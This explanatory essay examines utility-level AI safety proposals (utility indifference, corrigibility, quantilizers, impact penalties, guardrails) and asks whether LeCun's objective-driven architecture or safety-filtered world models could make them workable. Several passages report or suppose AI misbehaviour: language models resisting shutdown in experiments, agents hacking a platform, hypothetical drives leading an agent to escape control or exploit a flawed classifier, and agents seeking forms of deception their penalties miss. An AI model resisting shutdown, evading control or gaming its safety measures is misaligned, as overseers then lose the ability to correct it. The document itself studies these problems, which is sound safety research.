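# AI architectures with explicit objective modules, and the utility-level safety proposals they could bring back

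## What is a utility-level safety proposal, and what does it need from an architecture?

A utility-level safety proposal aims to make an artificial agent safer by changing the function it maximises or how it maximises that function. This utility function gives every outcome a number, so that the agent can prefer the action with the highest expected number. Many of these proposals date from the 2010s, when writers on AI risk commonly pictured a future machine as a planner with a goal written somewhere inside it. If the goal looked dangerous, a designer could add a term for shutdown, penalise side effects, or make the agent uncertain about what the goal was.

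The language models that came to dominate AI in the 2020s are trained end to end and have no goal that anyone can inspect and edit. Most of the older utility-level safety proposals fell out of use, though theorists went on refining them. Some researchers favour designs with an objective module, a separate part that scores states or plans and that people can read and replace. Such designs might make the older proposals usable again, but this depends on both the design and the proposal, because the proposals require quite different things from the architecture.

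### Choosing by expected utility

An expected-utility agent has beliefs, P(o|a), which give the probability of each outcome o if the agent takes action a, and it has a utility function, U(o). For each action it multiplies the utility of every possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the products. It then takes the action with the largest total:

choose the action a that maximises Σₒ P(o|a) · U(o)

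Suppose a delivery robot can reach an office by a shortcut through a furnished room or by a long corridor. Its designers value an on-time delivery at 10 and a late one at 4. The room contains a vase, which the designers didn't think to mention.

| | On time, vase intact | On time, vase broken | Late, vase intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Probability by the short cut | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
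| Probability by the corridor | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |

The short cut scores 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 = 10 and the corridor scores 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6, so the robot takes the short cut. The designers then change one entry, the utility of "on time, vase broken", from 10 to −10. The short cut now scores 7 − 3 = 4 and the corridor still scores 7.6, so the robot takes the corridor. The designers did not have to retrain the robot, and its beliefs about rooms and vases did not change.

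Even with the new entry, the robot will take the short cut if the risk to the vase is low enough. If the short cut breaks the vase only three times in a hundred, it scores 9.7 − 0.3 = 9.4, and the robot still takes it. The designers would have to set the utility of a broken vase below −70 to make the robot go round. A finite penalty produces only limited caution, and how much depends on the other utilities and the probabilities in the sum.

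In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive utilities from an agent's preferences among gambles (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, 2022). If the preferences satisfy four axioms, some utility function represents them, and only its zero point and unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Some safety proposals deliberately drop one of these axioms. The completeness axiom requires that, for any two gambles, the agent either prefers one or finds them equally good. The continuity axiom requires that, for any good, middling and bad prospect, some gamble between the good and the bad is exactly as attractive as the middling one, so nothing is infinitely more important than anything else.

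The theorem leaves open what a utility function is. It may correspond to something real in the agent, such as strength of desire, or it may be only a convenient way for an observer to summarize the agent's preferences. Philosophers and economists have argued about this for decades, but no machine's design depended on the answer. A utility-level proposal needs the function to be a working part of the machine, because editing an observer's summary would not change the agent.

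### What the proposals change

Much of this work responds to a worry about instrumental convergence, the thesis that certain means would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Examples are staying in operation and keeping one's goals intact. Capable agents are therefore likely to pursue these means, and so to resist shutdown, whatever their final goals.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the second of these claims does not follow from the first alone. An agent may have many goals, and some of them, such as respect for what people want, can conflict with self-preservation. A catastrophe would also make many goals harder to achieve, so an agent with those goals would have reason to let people stop it from causing one. The objection seems right as far as it goes. It also makes the design of the utility function more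 important, since whether the agent resists shutdown then depends on which goals the function includes and how much weight it gives each one.

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined an AI that people could blow up if it turned on them, and asked how to make it indifferent to whether the explosives went off. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set a more general aim: an agent that accepts correction or shutdown without resisting, manipulating people or trying to cause the shutdown. They also showed that the obvious fix, a payoff for shutting down on request, is hard to set, because the agent has reason to keep people from pressing the shutdown button if the payoff is too low, and to get it pressed if the payoff is too high. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presented Jessica Taylor's quantilizer,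 which keeps the utility function but maximises it less strongly. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue for three departures from the textbook agent, all discussed below.

| Proposal | What it does | What it edits in the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Makes two results of an event, such as "button pressed" and "button not pressed", equally valuable in expectation | The utilities of outcomes in which the event goes one way |
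| Lexicographic safety terms | Lets the task count only among options that do equally well on safety | The single number, which becomes a ranked list of numbers |
| Incomplete preferences | Leaves some pairs of options unranked | The completeness axiom |
| Impact penalties | Charges the agent for changing the world more than inaction would | An extra term in U |
| Quantilizers | Pick at random from the best few per cent of a trusted range of actions | The rule "take the maximum" |
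| Uncertainty about the objective | Has the agent serve a person's utility function that it does not know and must learn | U, which becomes a probability distribution over candidate functions |
| Evaluation by the current objective | Scores predicted futures by the objective in force now, whatever may replace it later | The version of the objective that judges a plan |

### Utility function, reward function, critic

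Writers on AI often use "reward" and "utility" interchangeably. The proposals in the table stop making sense if one does.

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a number, and adjusts itself so that actions that led to high numbers become more likely. The reward function is the rule that computes the number. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as typically a program running on a nearby computer, which is why they worry that a capable agent might interfere with it. A reward function can be tiny. For example, AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, learned from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Steven Byrnes, a researcher on the safety of brain-like AI, observes in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* that swapping the signs and training such a program again makes it get better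 at losing, while swapping them after training has ended leaves the trained network unchanged.

AlphaZero also has a critic, or value function, which is a learned estimate of the reward or cost that will follow from a state or plan. When AlphaZero looks ahead during a game, most of the lines of play it examines stop well short of a result, so it uses the critic to estimate how each would turn out.

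The reward function is therefore a training signal that shapes an agent's goals but need not be one of them. Byrnes explains in *Foom & Doom 2* that agents that plan generally judge a plan by querying the critic, because the reward function can score only what has already happened. Training brings the critic closer to the reward function in situations the agent has met, but the two can differ on a new kind of plan. The reward function corrects the critic only after the agent has carried out the plan, which is too late if the plan was for the agent to copy itself to another computer or rewrite the reward function. A safety term that programmers add to the reward function therefore affects the agent's planning only indirectly, by training the critic.

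Researchers disagree about whether trained agents come to pursue reward itself. On one view, reward only strengthens whatever computations preceded it, so the agent may end up with goals about chess or litter rather than reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an online forum, relays the essayist Gwern's opposing view that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Even if Gwern is right, that is a claim about what training produces, and "reward function" and "utility function" still mean different things.

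### Why a language model has no utility function to edit

A language model is first trained to predict the next token, a word or a piece of one, across an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the correct continuations more likely. The next stage is reinforcement learning. In the version that relies on human feedback, as Benavoli and colleagues describe it, people choose between pairs of answers, engineers train a reward model to predict those choices, and the reward model's scores guide further adjustment of the weights. In another version, the reward comes from tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems.

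*Foom & Doom 2* uses made-up figures to illustrate how much each training stage contributes. A model's chance of producing a correct answer to a hard proof might rise from 10⁻⁵⁰ in the untrained network to 0.1% after prediction, 1% after feedback and 30% after training on checkable tasks. The example shows why Byrnes regards reinforcement learning in these models mostly as a way of favouring some of the patterns of behaviour they have already learned through prediction. Byrnes expects the balance to shift if the last stage grows enough.

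The nearest candidate for U(o) in this system is the reward model, because it turns an answer into a number. But it is a separate network, as hard to read as the language model, and the language model does not need it to answer a question. Training with the reward model makes many small changes to weights that also carry grammar, geography and everything else the system has learned. Using the reward model after training as well would not help much. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, points out that this kind of training folds all norms into one learned number, so there is no separate term for obedience or caution that one could rank above the others.

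*Utility Engineering* (2025) tested whether 23 language models had consistent preferences by giving them forced choices between states of the world. It found that the probability of a circular preference (A over B, B over C, C over A) fell below 1% in the largest models, and that a fitted utility function accounted for the choices better as models grew. Larger models therefore choose more like agents with a well-defined utility function. But the fitted function is an observer's description of the choices and not a component of the model, so changing one of its entries from 10 to −10 would make the fit worse without changing the model.

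The method in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) gets closer to an objective that a person could read. It compares a model's responses at successive points in training and looks for objectives that can be described in plain language, where the model's scores on them follow a predictable trend. For example, it has recovered conciseness as an objective for summaries. Engineers would still have to go back to training to replace an objective.

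People can quickly edit the wording of a model's instructions. Thorstad recounts an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all released in 2025, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown cut this to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that the shutdown request took priority over any other instruction cut its rate to 2%. Researchers at DeepMind then eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply.

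So wording often works, and Thorstad reasonably takes these results as weak evidence for a general will to survive. Still, nobody could have worked out the 72% beforehand, whereas the −70 that changes the delivery robot's route can be worked out by hand. Benavoli and colleagues also note that, oddly, most models in the experiment that produced the 72% resisted more when the instruction was in the system prompt, the operator's standing text that usually takes precedence, than when it came from the user.

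### Five conditions

For a proposal from the table to work as intended, the system has to meet up to five conditions, which serve as the test in what follows:

1. Access: people can read the objective and replace it.
2. Control: the objective decides what the system does.
3. Reference: the objective's terms refer to the right things in the world model, the part of the system that predicts what will follow from an action.
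4. Counterfactuals: the system can compute the what-ifs that the proposal needs.
5. Persistence: the objective survives learning and self-modification.

Armstrong's utility indifference method assumes that people have access to the AI's utility function and can change or check it. They don't need to understand it. Armstrong intended the method for functions too complicated to follow, since the correction only subtracts one expected value and adds another. A cruder, human-readable version of the function would be enough to check that the two cases still balance. A language model has no explicit utility function to which people could apply the correction.

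An agent's utilities can control its behaviour to varying degrees, and lexicographic safety terms make it possible to measure the effect on safety. Nayebi gives an agent five utilities, ranked with deference to people at the top and the task at the bottom. For a single round of a game in which the agent can act, wait for a person or switch itself off, Nayebi proves that the probability of a safety failure is at most C × (ε_ctrl + 4ε_model). ε_ctrl measures how far the agent's behaviour falls short of the best behaviour by its own utilities, ε_model measures how far the learned utilities differ from the intended ones, and C grows as the margins between the priority levels shrink. An agent that runs mostly on habits its planner never checked may have a large ε_ctrl, and the bound can then exceed 1 and guarantee nothing.

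Any proposal with a term for shutdown has to specify what "shut down" refers to. Soares and colleagues ask what it should mean for an agent that is halfway through putting up a building. Dropping control of its heavy machinery at once may endanger people nearby, but if the agent first takes apart what it has built, some of it has to keep running for hours or days. A learned world model makes the problem harder because it represents a situation as a latent state, an internal vector with no entry labelled "shut down", so someone has to find or train a component that picks out the right situations. Soares and colleagues also warn that an agent with a motive to deceive would respond to a penalty for deception by looking for ways to mislead people that the penalty's definition doesn't cover.

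To penalize an agent for its impact, the system must compare what follows from the agent's action with what would have followed from doing nothing. Nayebi adds an imaginary "do nothing" action that is used only in the calculation and that the agent can never take. The comparison is easy in that one-round game because doing nothing leaves the world unchanged. A kitchen or a market changes even when the agent does nothing, so the model has to predict those changes.

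The case for persistence comes from a flaw in utility indifference. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that must write the control software for a fleet of construction machines. Utility indifference compensates the agent for whatever it would lose through shutdown, so the agent has no reason to accept any inconvenience to make the machines obey a shutdown command. As a result, the machines lack the safety term that the agent itself still has.

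Persistence can also limit people's access to the objective. Soares and colleagues draw on Stephen Omohundro's argument that a utility maximiser has reason to preserve its utility function, because a successor with different goals would do less for its present ones. Such an agent guards its objective against its programmers as well as against accidents. Everitt and colleagues find that an agent that uses its current objective for evaluation may protect that objective if it takes into account how a new one would change its later actions. If it ignores this effect, it lets people make the change.

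### The designs to test

Three families of design would bring back an objective module. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has proposed objective-driven agents, whose planner searches for actions that score well under a written cost. That cost includes guardrail costs, fixed terms meant to make dangerous plans score badly whatever the task. In brain-like systems, programmers would write basic drives by hand, similar to the hunger and pain that the hypothalamus and brainstem supply, and learning would build everything else on top of them. World-model-plus-verifier schemes add a component that checks a system or plan against a safety specification, a mathematical statement of which effects on the world are acceptable.

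In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes calls LeCun's account of what should go into the cost module "cursory and flawed", but credits LeCun with having offered one. Byrnes is no more confident about brain-like systems. According to *Foom & Doom 2*, their source code will have a slot for a reward function, and nobody yet knows what to write there that would keep the system from trying to kill everyone.

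## How does LeCun's objective-driven design separate the objective from the rest?

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) proposes an agent that keeps its objective in a separate module. LeCun, then at Meta, called the text a position paper and wrote that almost all of its ideas had appeared before. He contributed a way to assemble them. The agent acts to keep low a single number that LeCun calls energy and describes as the agent's discomfort. Energy therefore works like a utility function with the sign reversed.

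### The modules

Perception turns sensor readings into an estimate of the current state of the world. The world model fills in what the sensors missed and predicts the states that a sequence of actions would lead to. Both work with latent states instead of images. In LeCun's preferred training method, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), one network compresses an observation into a latent state and a second learns to predict the next latent state, so the latent states leave out unpredictable details. LeCun compares this to the ideal gas law, which predicts the pressure of a gas without tracking its molecules (LeCun and Manyika, *Learning Abstractions*, 2026).

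The actor proposes actions and serves as the planner. Short-term memory stores past, present and predicted states, each with its energy. The configurator prepares the other modules for the current task, for instance by priming perception to pick out the relevant information and setting the weights in the cost module.

The cost module is the objective module of this design, and it has two parts. Programmers write the intrinsic cost, and learning cannot change it. LeCun's candidates for its terms include pain (a force overload, say, or extreme heat), hunger (a low battery), curiosity, and enjoyment of human company. The critic is a network that learns to predict the intrinsic cost of later states. The cost of a state s is a weighted sum over both parts:

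C(s) = Σᵢ uᵢ · ICᵢ(s) + Σⱼ vⱼ · TCⱼ(s)

Each ICᵢ is one intrinsic term, and each TCⱼ ("trainable cost") is one part of the critic. The configurator sets the weights uᵢ and vⱼ, which lets the agent focus on different subgoals at different times.

To train the critic, the system retrieves an old state from memory together with the intrinsic cost recorded some time later. It then adjusts the critic to reduce the squared difference between that cost and the critic's prediction.

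Instead of writing the agent's objective, programmers could hard-code its behaviour, have it copy a teacher, or have it infer the teacher's objective. LeCun prefers writing an objective to hard-coding behaviour because it is less work and because fixed behaviour fails when conditions change. An agent with an objective can then look for another way to satisfy it.

### One planning cycle

When the agent plans, it goes through seven steps:

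1. Perception computes the current state, s[0], and the cost module scores it.
2. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, a[0] to a[T].
3. The world model predicts the state after each action: s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]).
4. The cost module scores every predicted state and adds up the scores: F = Σₜ C(s[t]).
5. The actor changes the sequence to lower F, and steps 2 to 5 repeat until it has found a low-cost plan.
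6. The actor carries out the first action, or the first few, and the cycle starts again from a new observation.
7. Memory stores the states and their costs, which later serve to train the critic.

Step 5 is easiest when every module is differentiable, meaning that the system can calculate how a small change in any action would change F. The actor then adjusts all the actions in the direction that lowers F. If the cost jumps abruptly, or if the agent has only a few discrete actions, the actor can use tree search or another method that doesn't need this calculation. Control engineers have long planned this way and call it model-predictive control. They traditionally write their models and costs by hand, whereas LeCun's agent learns its world model and part of its cost.

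LeCun's intrinsic cost can score states that the world model has only predicted, which an ordinary reward function cannot do. A term written into the cost can therefore count against a plan before the agent acts on it. The agent relies on the critic mainly for consequences beyond the last predicted state.

Planning is slow, and the agent has only one world model, which it can use for only one task at a time. LeCun therefore adds a reactive mode, in which a policy network maps the current state directly to an action. The policy learns by copying the planner's results. In this mode, the agent chooses actions without using the world model or the cost module.

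### From drives to guardrails

In the Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) divided the objective differently, into a task objective, which measures how far the agent is from its goal, and guardrail objectives, which are "immutable objective terms that ensure safety". In the lecture's diagrams, the task cost applies to the final state of a plan, while the guardrail costs apply to every state along the way, so a good final state can't make up for dangerous states earlier in the plan.

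LeCun also proposes planning at several levels. For a trip from an office in New York to Paris, the top level minimises the distance to Paris, and the first step in its plan is to get to the airport. Reaching the airport then becomes the goal of the level below, which plans to go down to the street and find a taxi. Each level has its own guardrails.

LeCun gave examples of guardrails in August 2025, after Geoffrey Hinton urged researchers to build something like maternal instincts into AI. According to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital*, LeCun called this a simplified version of his own proposal and named submission to humans and empathy as the two essential guardrails. He also wanted many simpler ones. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* lists two of them: not running people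 over, and not swinging an arm near people, especially while holding a kitchen knife.

A programmer could make a fair attempt at the knife rule by combining the predicted speed of the arm, its distance from the nearest person and what the hand is holding. Submission to humans is much harder to write down. The programmer would have to decide which humans the agent should obey, what it should do when they disagree, and whether persuading someone to change an order counts as obeying it.

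### Penalty or hard constraint?

Suppose a kitchen robot holding a knife has to reach across a worktop, and a person is standing beside it. Reaching across now has a task cost of 2, and waiting for the person to move has a task cost of 8. Reaching now also has a guardrail cost of 1, because it swings the knife near a person. The designers multiply the guardrail cost by a weight and add it to the task cost, and the robot takes the plan with the lower total.

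| | Reach now | Wait | The robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail weight 5 | 2 + 5 = 7 | 8 | reaches |
| Guardrail weight 10 | 2 + 10 = 12 | 8 | waits |
| Guardrail weight 10, task weight doubled | 4 + 10 = 14 | 16 | reaches |
| Hard constraint, any task weight | not allowed | allowed | waits |

In the third row, the task outweighs the guardrail because it is more urgent and has a higher weight, even though the guardrail and its weight are unchanged. The same thing would happen at the original task weight if the person stayed long enough for the cost of waiting to exceed 12.

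A low probability of harm shrinks the penalty too, as it did for the delivery robot's vase. If there is a one-in-twenty chance that the person is within reach, a planner that averages over outcomes applies a penalty of 0.5 instead of 10. LeCun's lecture also allows for worst-case planning, which would apply the full 10 to any such outcome that is plausible under the model.

With a hard constraint, the planner instead discards every plan that breaks the guardrail at any step, then picks the best-scoring plan from the rest. No task, however urgent, can justify breaking the guardrail, so the design gives up the continuity axiom in much the same way as a lexicographic safety term does. If the person never leaves, the robot never gets the job done, so the designers need to give it something safe to do instead. The chance of an accident will also rarely be exactly zero in a good world model, so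 the designers have to choose how much risk to allow. They may also have to give up the smooth slopes that make step 5 fast.

LeCun's equations describe a penalty. The 2022 cost is a weighted sum, and in the lecture the planner looks for actions that minimise the objectives. Meta AI's summary of the 2022 design, *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, lists damage to the agent and breaking a hard-coded behavioural constraint as forms of discomfort. LeCun's public statements since then sound more like a hard constraint, with the agent pursuing its objective "subject to" guardrails. He may not see much difference, since the 2022 paper treats constraint satisfaction and energy minimisation as two names for the same kind of reasoning. But a penalty gives the same result as a hard constraint only if it is larger than anything the agent could gain on the task by violating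 the constraint.

The 2022 design has another gap. The intrinsic terms are immutable, but the configurator sets their weights, so it could reduce a guardrail's weight almost to zero without changing its formula. Designers could close the gap by making the guardrails' weights immutable too, or by turning the guardrails into hard constraints.

### What LeCun claims

LeCun's strongest safety claim is that a system with his architecture "can do nothing else but accomplish this objective subject to the guardrails", and would therefore be safe by construction. He made the claim in a July 2025 interview with Nicholas Thompson of *The Atlantic*, which Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025) transcribes. He contrasted such a system with a language model, whose prompt is a weak specification because its effect depends on how developers trained the model.

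The contrast is partly justified, because a language model may or may not follow a safety instruction, as the shutdown experiments with Grok 4 showed, while a planner that minimises a cost has to count any guardrail term in that cost. Clever wording in a request can't make the planner ignore the term, provided that the request can change only the task and not the guardrails or their weights.

LeCun's design guarantees only that the planner will look for plans that score well. Whether those plans are safe depends on what the guardrails measure. LeCun told Thompson that designing guardrails is "not a solved problem", though a feasible one. He expected engineers to solve it through decades of refinement, as they had with jetliner safety, and thought a harmful AI system about as likely as the next jetliner blowing up. Thompson pointed out that regulators check every new jet engine but hardly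 check AI. LeCun replied that medical and driver-assistance systems do need approval, and that chatbots are too weak to do major harm.

LeCun has not grown more worried since. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, asked him about recent incidents with rogue agents, including one in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He blamed leaky sandboxes, the enclosures meant to contain the agents, and said that the agents were doing exactly what people had asked them to do. He may well be right, but this is a weak defence of his own design, because an objective-driven agent with a badly written guardrail would also do exactly what people had asked, including things the guardrail should have prevented.

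Yoshua Bengio would prefer that the most trusted system have no goals. *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (Bengio, 2025) proposes a non-agentic AI that is designed to understand the world and can act as a guardrail for agents that do have goals. This guardrail would be a separate system that evaluates the agent, whereas LeCun's guardrails are part of the agent's own objective.

### Byrnes's reply

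In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) accepts the architecture as a possible route to powerful AI but objects to what LeCun would put in the intrinsic cost. Byrnes argues that three of the suggested terms (hunger, pain and curiosity) would give the agent reasons to escape control. If people might decline to recharge it, an agent with a cost for a low battery has reason to charm them into doing so or, more effectively, to find a way to recharge without asking. Similarly, an agent that avoids pain has reason to keep people from being able to hurt it, and a curious agent has reason to keep them from being able to bore it.

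Byrnes thinks that deleting these three terms would not solve the problem. Curiosity may be necessary for the agent to learn, and a useful goal such as designing a better solar cell creates the same incentives. Treating the agent well would not be enough either. People with no concern for others also feel hunger and pain, and treating them kindly does not reliably make them kind. The agent would need some concern for people as an end in itself.

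LeCun suggests social drives, such as pleasure at human joy and displeasure at human pain, but gives no method for computing them, so Byrnes sketches one. Workers watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions: whether the robot is interacting with people, whether people nearby are joyful, whether it has human company, whether someone is praising it, and whether someone is in pain. Engineers combine the ratings into one score, with pain counting against it. They train a network to predict the score, then freeze the network and install it in the intrinsic cost.

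Byrnes imagines a robot that straps people to beds and keeps them on heroin until they thank it deliriously for every dose. The robot would be surrounded by people who praise it and show joy but no pain, so this scene could earn an excellent score. Byrnes acknowledges that the robot wouldn't necessarily try to do this, but nothing in the score would discourage it.

Even a better set of questions would leave two problems of generalisation. The frozen classifier has to score scenes unlike any that the workers rated, and the critic has to predict the cost of plans unlike any the agent has tried. Networks often make mistakes on unfamiliar inputs, and the agent's own search makes those mistakes more likely to matter. A robot whose classifier gives high scores to films of happy people might start editing films and discover that some odd texture produces an extremely high score. If the critic badly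 underestimates the cost of one strange plan among millions, a planner looking for the lowest cost will tend to pick that plan.

LeCun's design may slightly reduce the critic's problem, because the intrinsic cost can score predicted states directly. This doesn't help with the classifier's errors, because the planner can then search for them among predicted states without first encountering them in the world.

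An obvious fix is to penalize the agent for entering unfamiliar situations. Byrnes sees some promise in this idea but no workable version yet, because the simplest versions would also prevent the agent from learning new things or doing research.

A commenter on the post objected that the intrinsic cost would receive latent states, not raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might make the classifier's errors less severe but thought it would make rating harder. A latent state may reflect how the agent is thinking about a scene as well as what is in it. If someone feels physically well but is in mental distress, the right score may depend on which of the two the agent has in mind, and raters could not easily tell.

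Roman Leventov, who had also commented on a draft, suggested training separate networks to translate latent states into text. People would then have to understand only the states, not the inner workings of the much larger networks that produce them. Leventov did not know how to train the translators alongside the critic but expected this to be an ordinary engineering problem. However, a translator is another learned network, and its mistakes would be hard to spot in unfamiliar states, where people most need it. Leventov developed these replies in a separate post, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (H-JEPA is the multi-level version of LeCun's world model).

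Another reader suggested taking a network that had already learned about human body language from large amounts of video and training it to rate feelings. Byrnes had assumed that engineers would do something like this. Better pre-training would make the classifier more accurate on ordinary scenes, but it would not stop a planner from searching for unusual ones.

Byrnes's case against LeCun's drives is convincing, because nobody has written an intrinsic cost that there is good reason to trust in a very capable agent. His prediction that a very capable agent with these drives would turn against people is less certain, because it depends on a reconstruction of a few phrases in LeCun's paper. Byrnes also sees an advantage in the architecture. The world model and the critic may each contain a trillion unreadable numbers, but engineers know where each module is stored, what it does and what updates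 it, which allows interventions that have no counterpart in a language model.

### What AMI Labs has made public

LeCun's position paper leaves every module vague, not just the intrinsic cost, and one could defend him on that ground. Byrnes answers that the order of the work matters, because if researchers finish the world model and the planner first, they will know how to build a capable agent before anyone knows how to make it care about people.

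LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is currently working on the world model. He told Meta in November 2025 that he was leaving, and *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) gives the new company's reported seed funding as $1 billion. In *Learning Abstractions*, where he appears as AMI Labs' executive chairman, he explains planning as specifying a target state and searching for the actions that lead to it. His explanation includes a task objective but no guardrails.

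AMI Labs appears to have published no guardrail design as of late 2026. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), summarising a September TechCrunch report, quotes Michael Rabbat, AMI Labs' vice president of world models, as saying that the company is in a "research and building phase". Rabbat would not discuss product plans. AMI Labs may be developing guardrails, but outsiders can assess only LeCun's earlier descriptions.

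### The five conditions

LeCun's design gives people much better access to the objective than a language model does. Anyone can read a term that compares the battery's charge with a threshold, and engineers can replace the task objective at any time. A frozen classifier for joy is no easier to read than other networks, but it is a separate part that they could swap. However, LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be protected from outside modification as well as from learning. If this applies to the owners too, they couldn't fix a mistake in a guardrail until the next version of the agent.

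The objective controls behaviour only while the agent is planning. In reactive mode, a guardrail affects behaviour only through the examples the policy learned from, so in an unfamiliar situation the policy may do something the planner would have rejected. Nayebi's ε_ctrl measures this gap between an agent's behaviour and its own utilities. Designers could require the agent to plan before any dangerous action, but some component would first have to recognise the danger, and in a robot holding a knife it would have to do so quickly.

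The design's weakest point is reference, the link between a guardrail and the things in the world it is meant to cover. A guardrail can score only what the latent state contains, and JEPA is designed to leave out what it cannot predict. Where a passer-by will step next is hard to predict, but a guardrail against running people over depends on that information. Planning at several levels adds to the problem because a high-level state such as "at the airport" doesn't represent pedestrians. The guardrails at the lowest level would have to account for whatever the higher levels left out.

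Counterfactuals are the design's strongest point. In every cycle, the planner has the world model predict the results of actions that the agent will never take, and "do nothing" could be another action sequence for the planner to consider. An impact penalty would therefore need no new components, though the predictions would have to be good enough to compare.

Freezing the intrinsic cost gives it only limited persistence. Byrnes points out that the world model keeps learning, so the meaning of its latent states can shift while the frozen terms that take them as input stay the same. A term that once responded to human pain might come to respond to something else. Leventov proposes slowing changes to the world model so that the critic, the translators and people's own understanding can keep up, which might mean few major changes in any five-year period. That would be a serious drawback for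 an agent whose main attraction is its ability to learn how the world works. Freezing also does not carry the guardrails over into software that the agent writes for other machines, which is the problem in Soares and colleagues' construction example.

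## Do explicit safety costs hold up in the learned world models built so far?

LeCun's guardrails are still a proposal, but roboticists already add safety terms to learned world models and count how often the robot still spills, burns or hits something. These terms prevent most accidents when the hazard is physical, the sensors detect it and the latent state retains that information. If any of these conditions fails, a safety term can meet its statistical target and still fail to protect against the hazard that matters most.

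### How a safety term attaches to a world model

A typical system, like LeCun's design, has an encoder and a dynamics model that predicts the next latent state, z′, from the current state, z, and an action, a. Engineers add a safety classifier, ℓ(z), trained on labelled examples of safe and unsafe states. It outputs a positive number for a safe state and a negative number for an unsafe one. Like LeCun's guardrail costs, the classifier can score predicted states.

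In many of these systems, a separate policy proposes an action, and the safety system either allows or overrides it. The classifier therefore serves as a hard constraint rather than a penalty in the planner's cost. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tests two ways of doing this.

Least-restrictive filtering relies on a critic, which learns from the world model's predictions:

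Q(z, a) = min{ ℓ(z), max over a′ of Q(z′, a′) }

Q is the lowest safety score the robot will reach if it takes action a now and the safest available actions afterwards. If Q for the proposed action is above a threshold ε, the robot takes that action. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest Q. The method is called least restrictive because it overrides the policy only when the robot is close to a state from which no action can keep it safe.

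Model-predictive shielding uses the world model to predict the next few states under the proposed plan, and the classifier gives each state a probability of failure. If the highest probability is below ε, the robot carries out the plan, or the first part of it. If not, it switches to a backup plan that engineers have prepared, such as holding still. Shielding needs no critic, so it depends on one fewer learned network than the filter, but it can't detect failures beyond the last predicted state. The filter can in principle detect failures much further ahead.

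### When the sensors miss the hazard

In the first of two experiments by Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, a robot arm holds a pan of wax over a hotplate and must not let the wax get hotter than 72°C. The policy being filtered leaves the pan where it is, so the filter has to lift it in time. The filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials when it had both an ordinary camera and an infrared camera, but failed to lift it in 85% of trials with the ordinary camera alone.

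The researchers call this an estimation gap, meaning that the observations don't show whether the system is currently safe. They estimated that the ordinary image removes only 22% of the uncertainty about whether the wax is too hot, compared with 80% for the infrared image. A simple classifier using the ordinary image was still right 87% of the time, mainly because the wax is usually at a safe temperature. An engineer who looked only at accuracy could easily have missed the problem.

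The camera-only filter often intervened well before the wax overheated, but then left the pan on the heat. Its world model had not learned that lifting the pan makes the wax safer. The model predicted that the wax would overheat even when given a recording in which the robot lifted the pan safely.

In one simulation, a vehicle heats up while it is on a hot plate, but it looks burnt in the camera image only after it has left. A filter trained on these images learned to stop the vehicle on the plate, where it overheated without ever looking burnt. This satisfied the filter's safety term, which measured visible damage instead of heat. With infrared images as well, the filter drove the vehicle off in time.

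In the second experiment, a policy tips an opaque bottle, which may be empty or full of rice, over a plate. The camera can show a spill once it has happened but can't show beforehand whether the bottle contains rice, so this is a prediction gap. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model put the chance of a spill below 20% for more than half of the action sequences that caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor on the robot's finger made this mistake only once.

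For the wax task, the researchers kept the ordinary camera as the only input but trained the world model to predict the infrared image too. The resulting filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. It still couldn't determine how hot the wax was, so it intervened earlier than the filter with infrared input, and at less consistent temperatures.

For the rice, they adjusted the threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses held-out examples to limit how often a system makes a given kind of mistake. They recorded 50 spills and the probability of failure that the model had assigned to each. They decided to tolerate missing about 12% of spills, which put the threshold at the sixth-lowest of the 50 probabilities. The threshold was 0.24 for the model with touch and only 0.02 for the camera-only model, which had assigned low probabilities to so many real spills.

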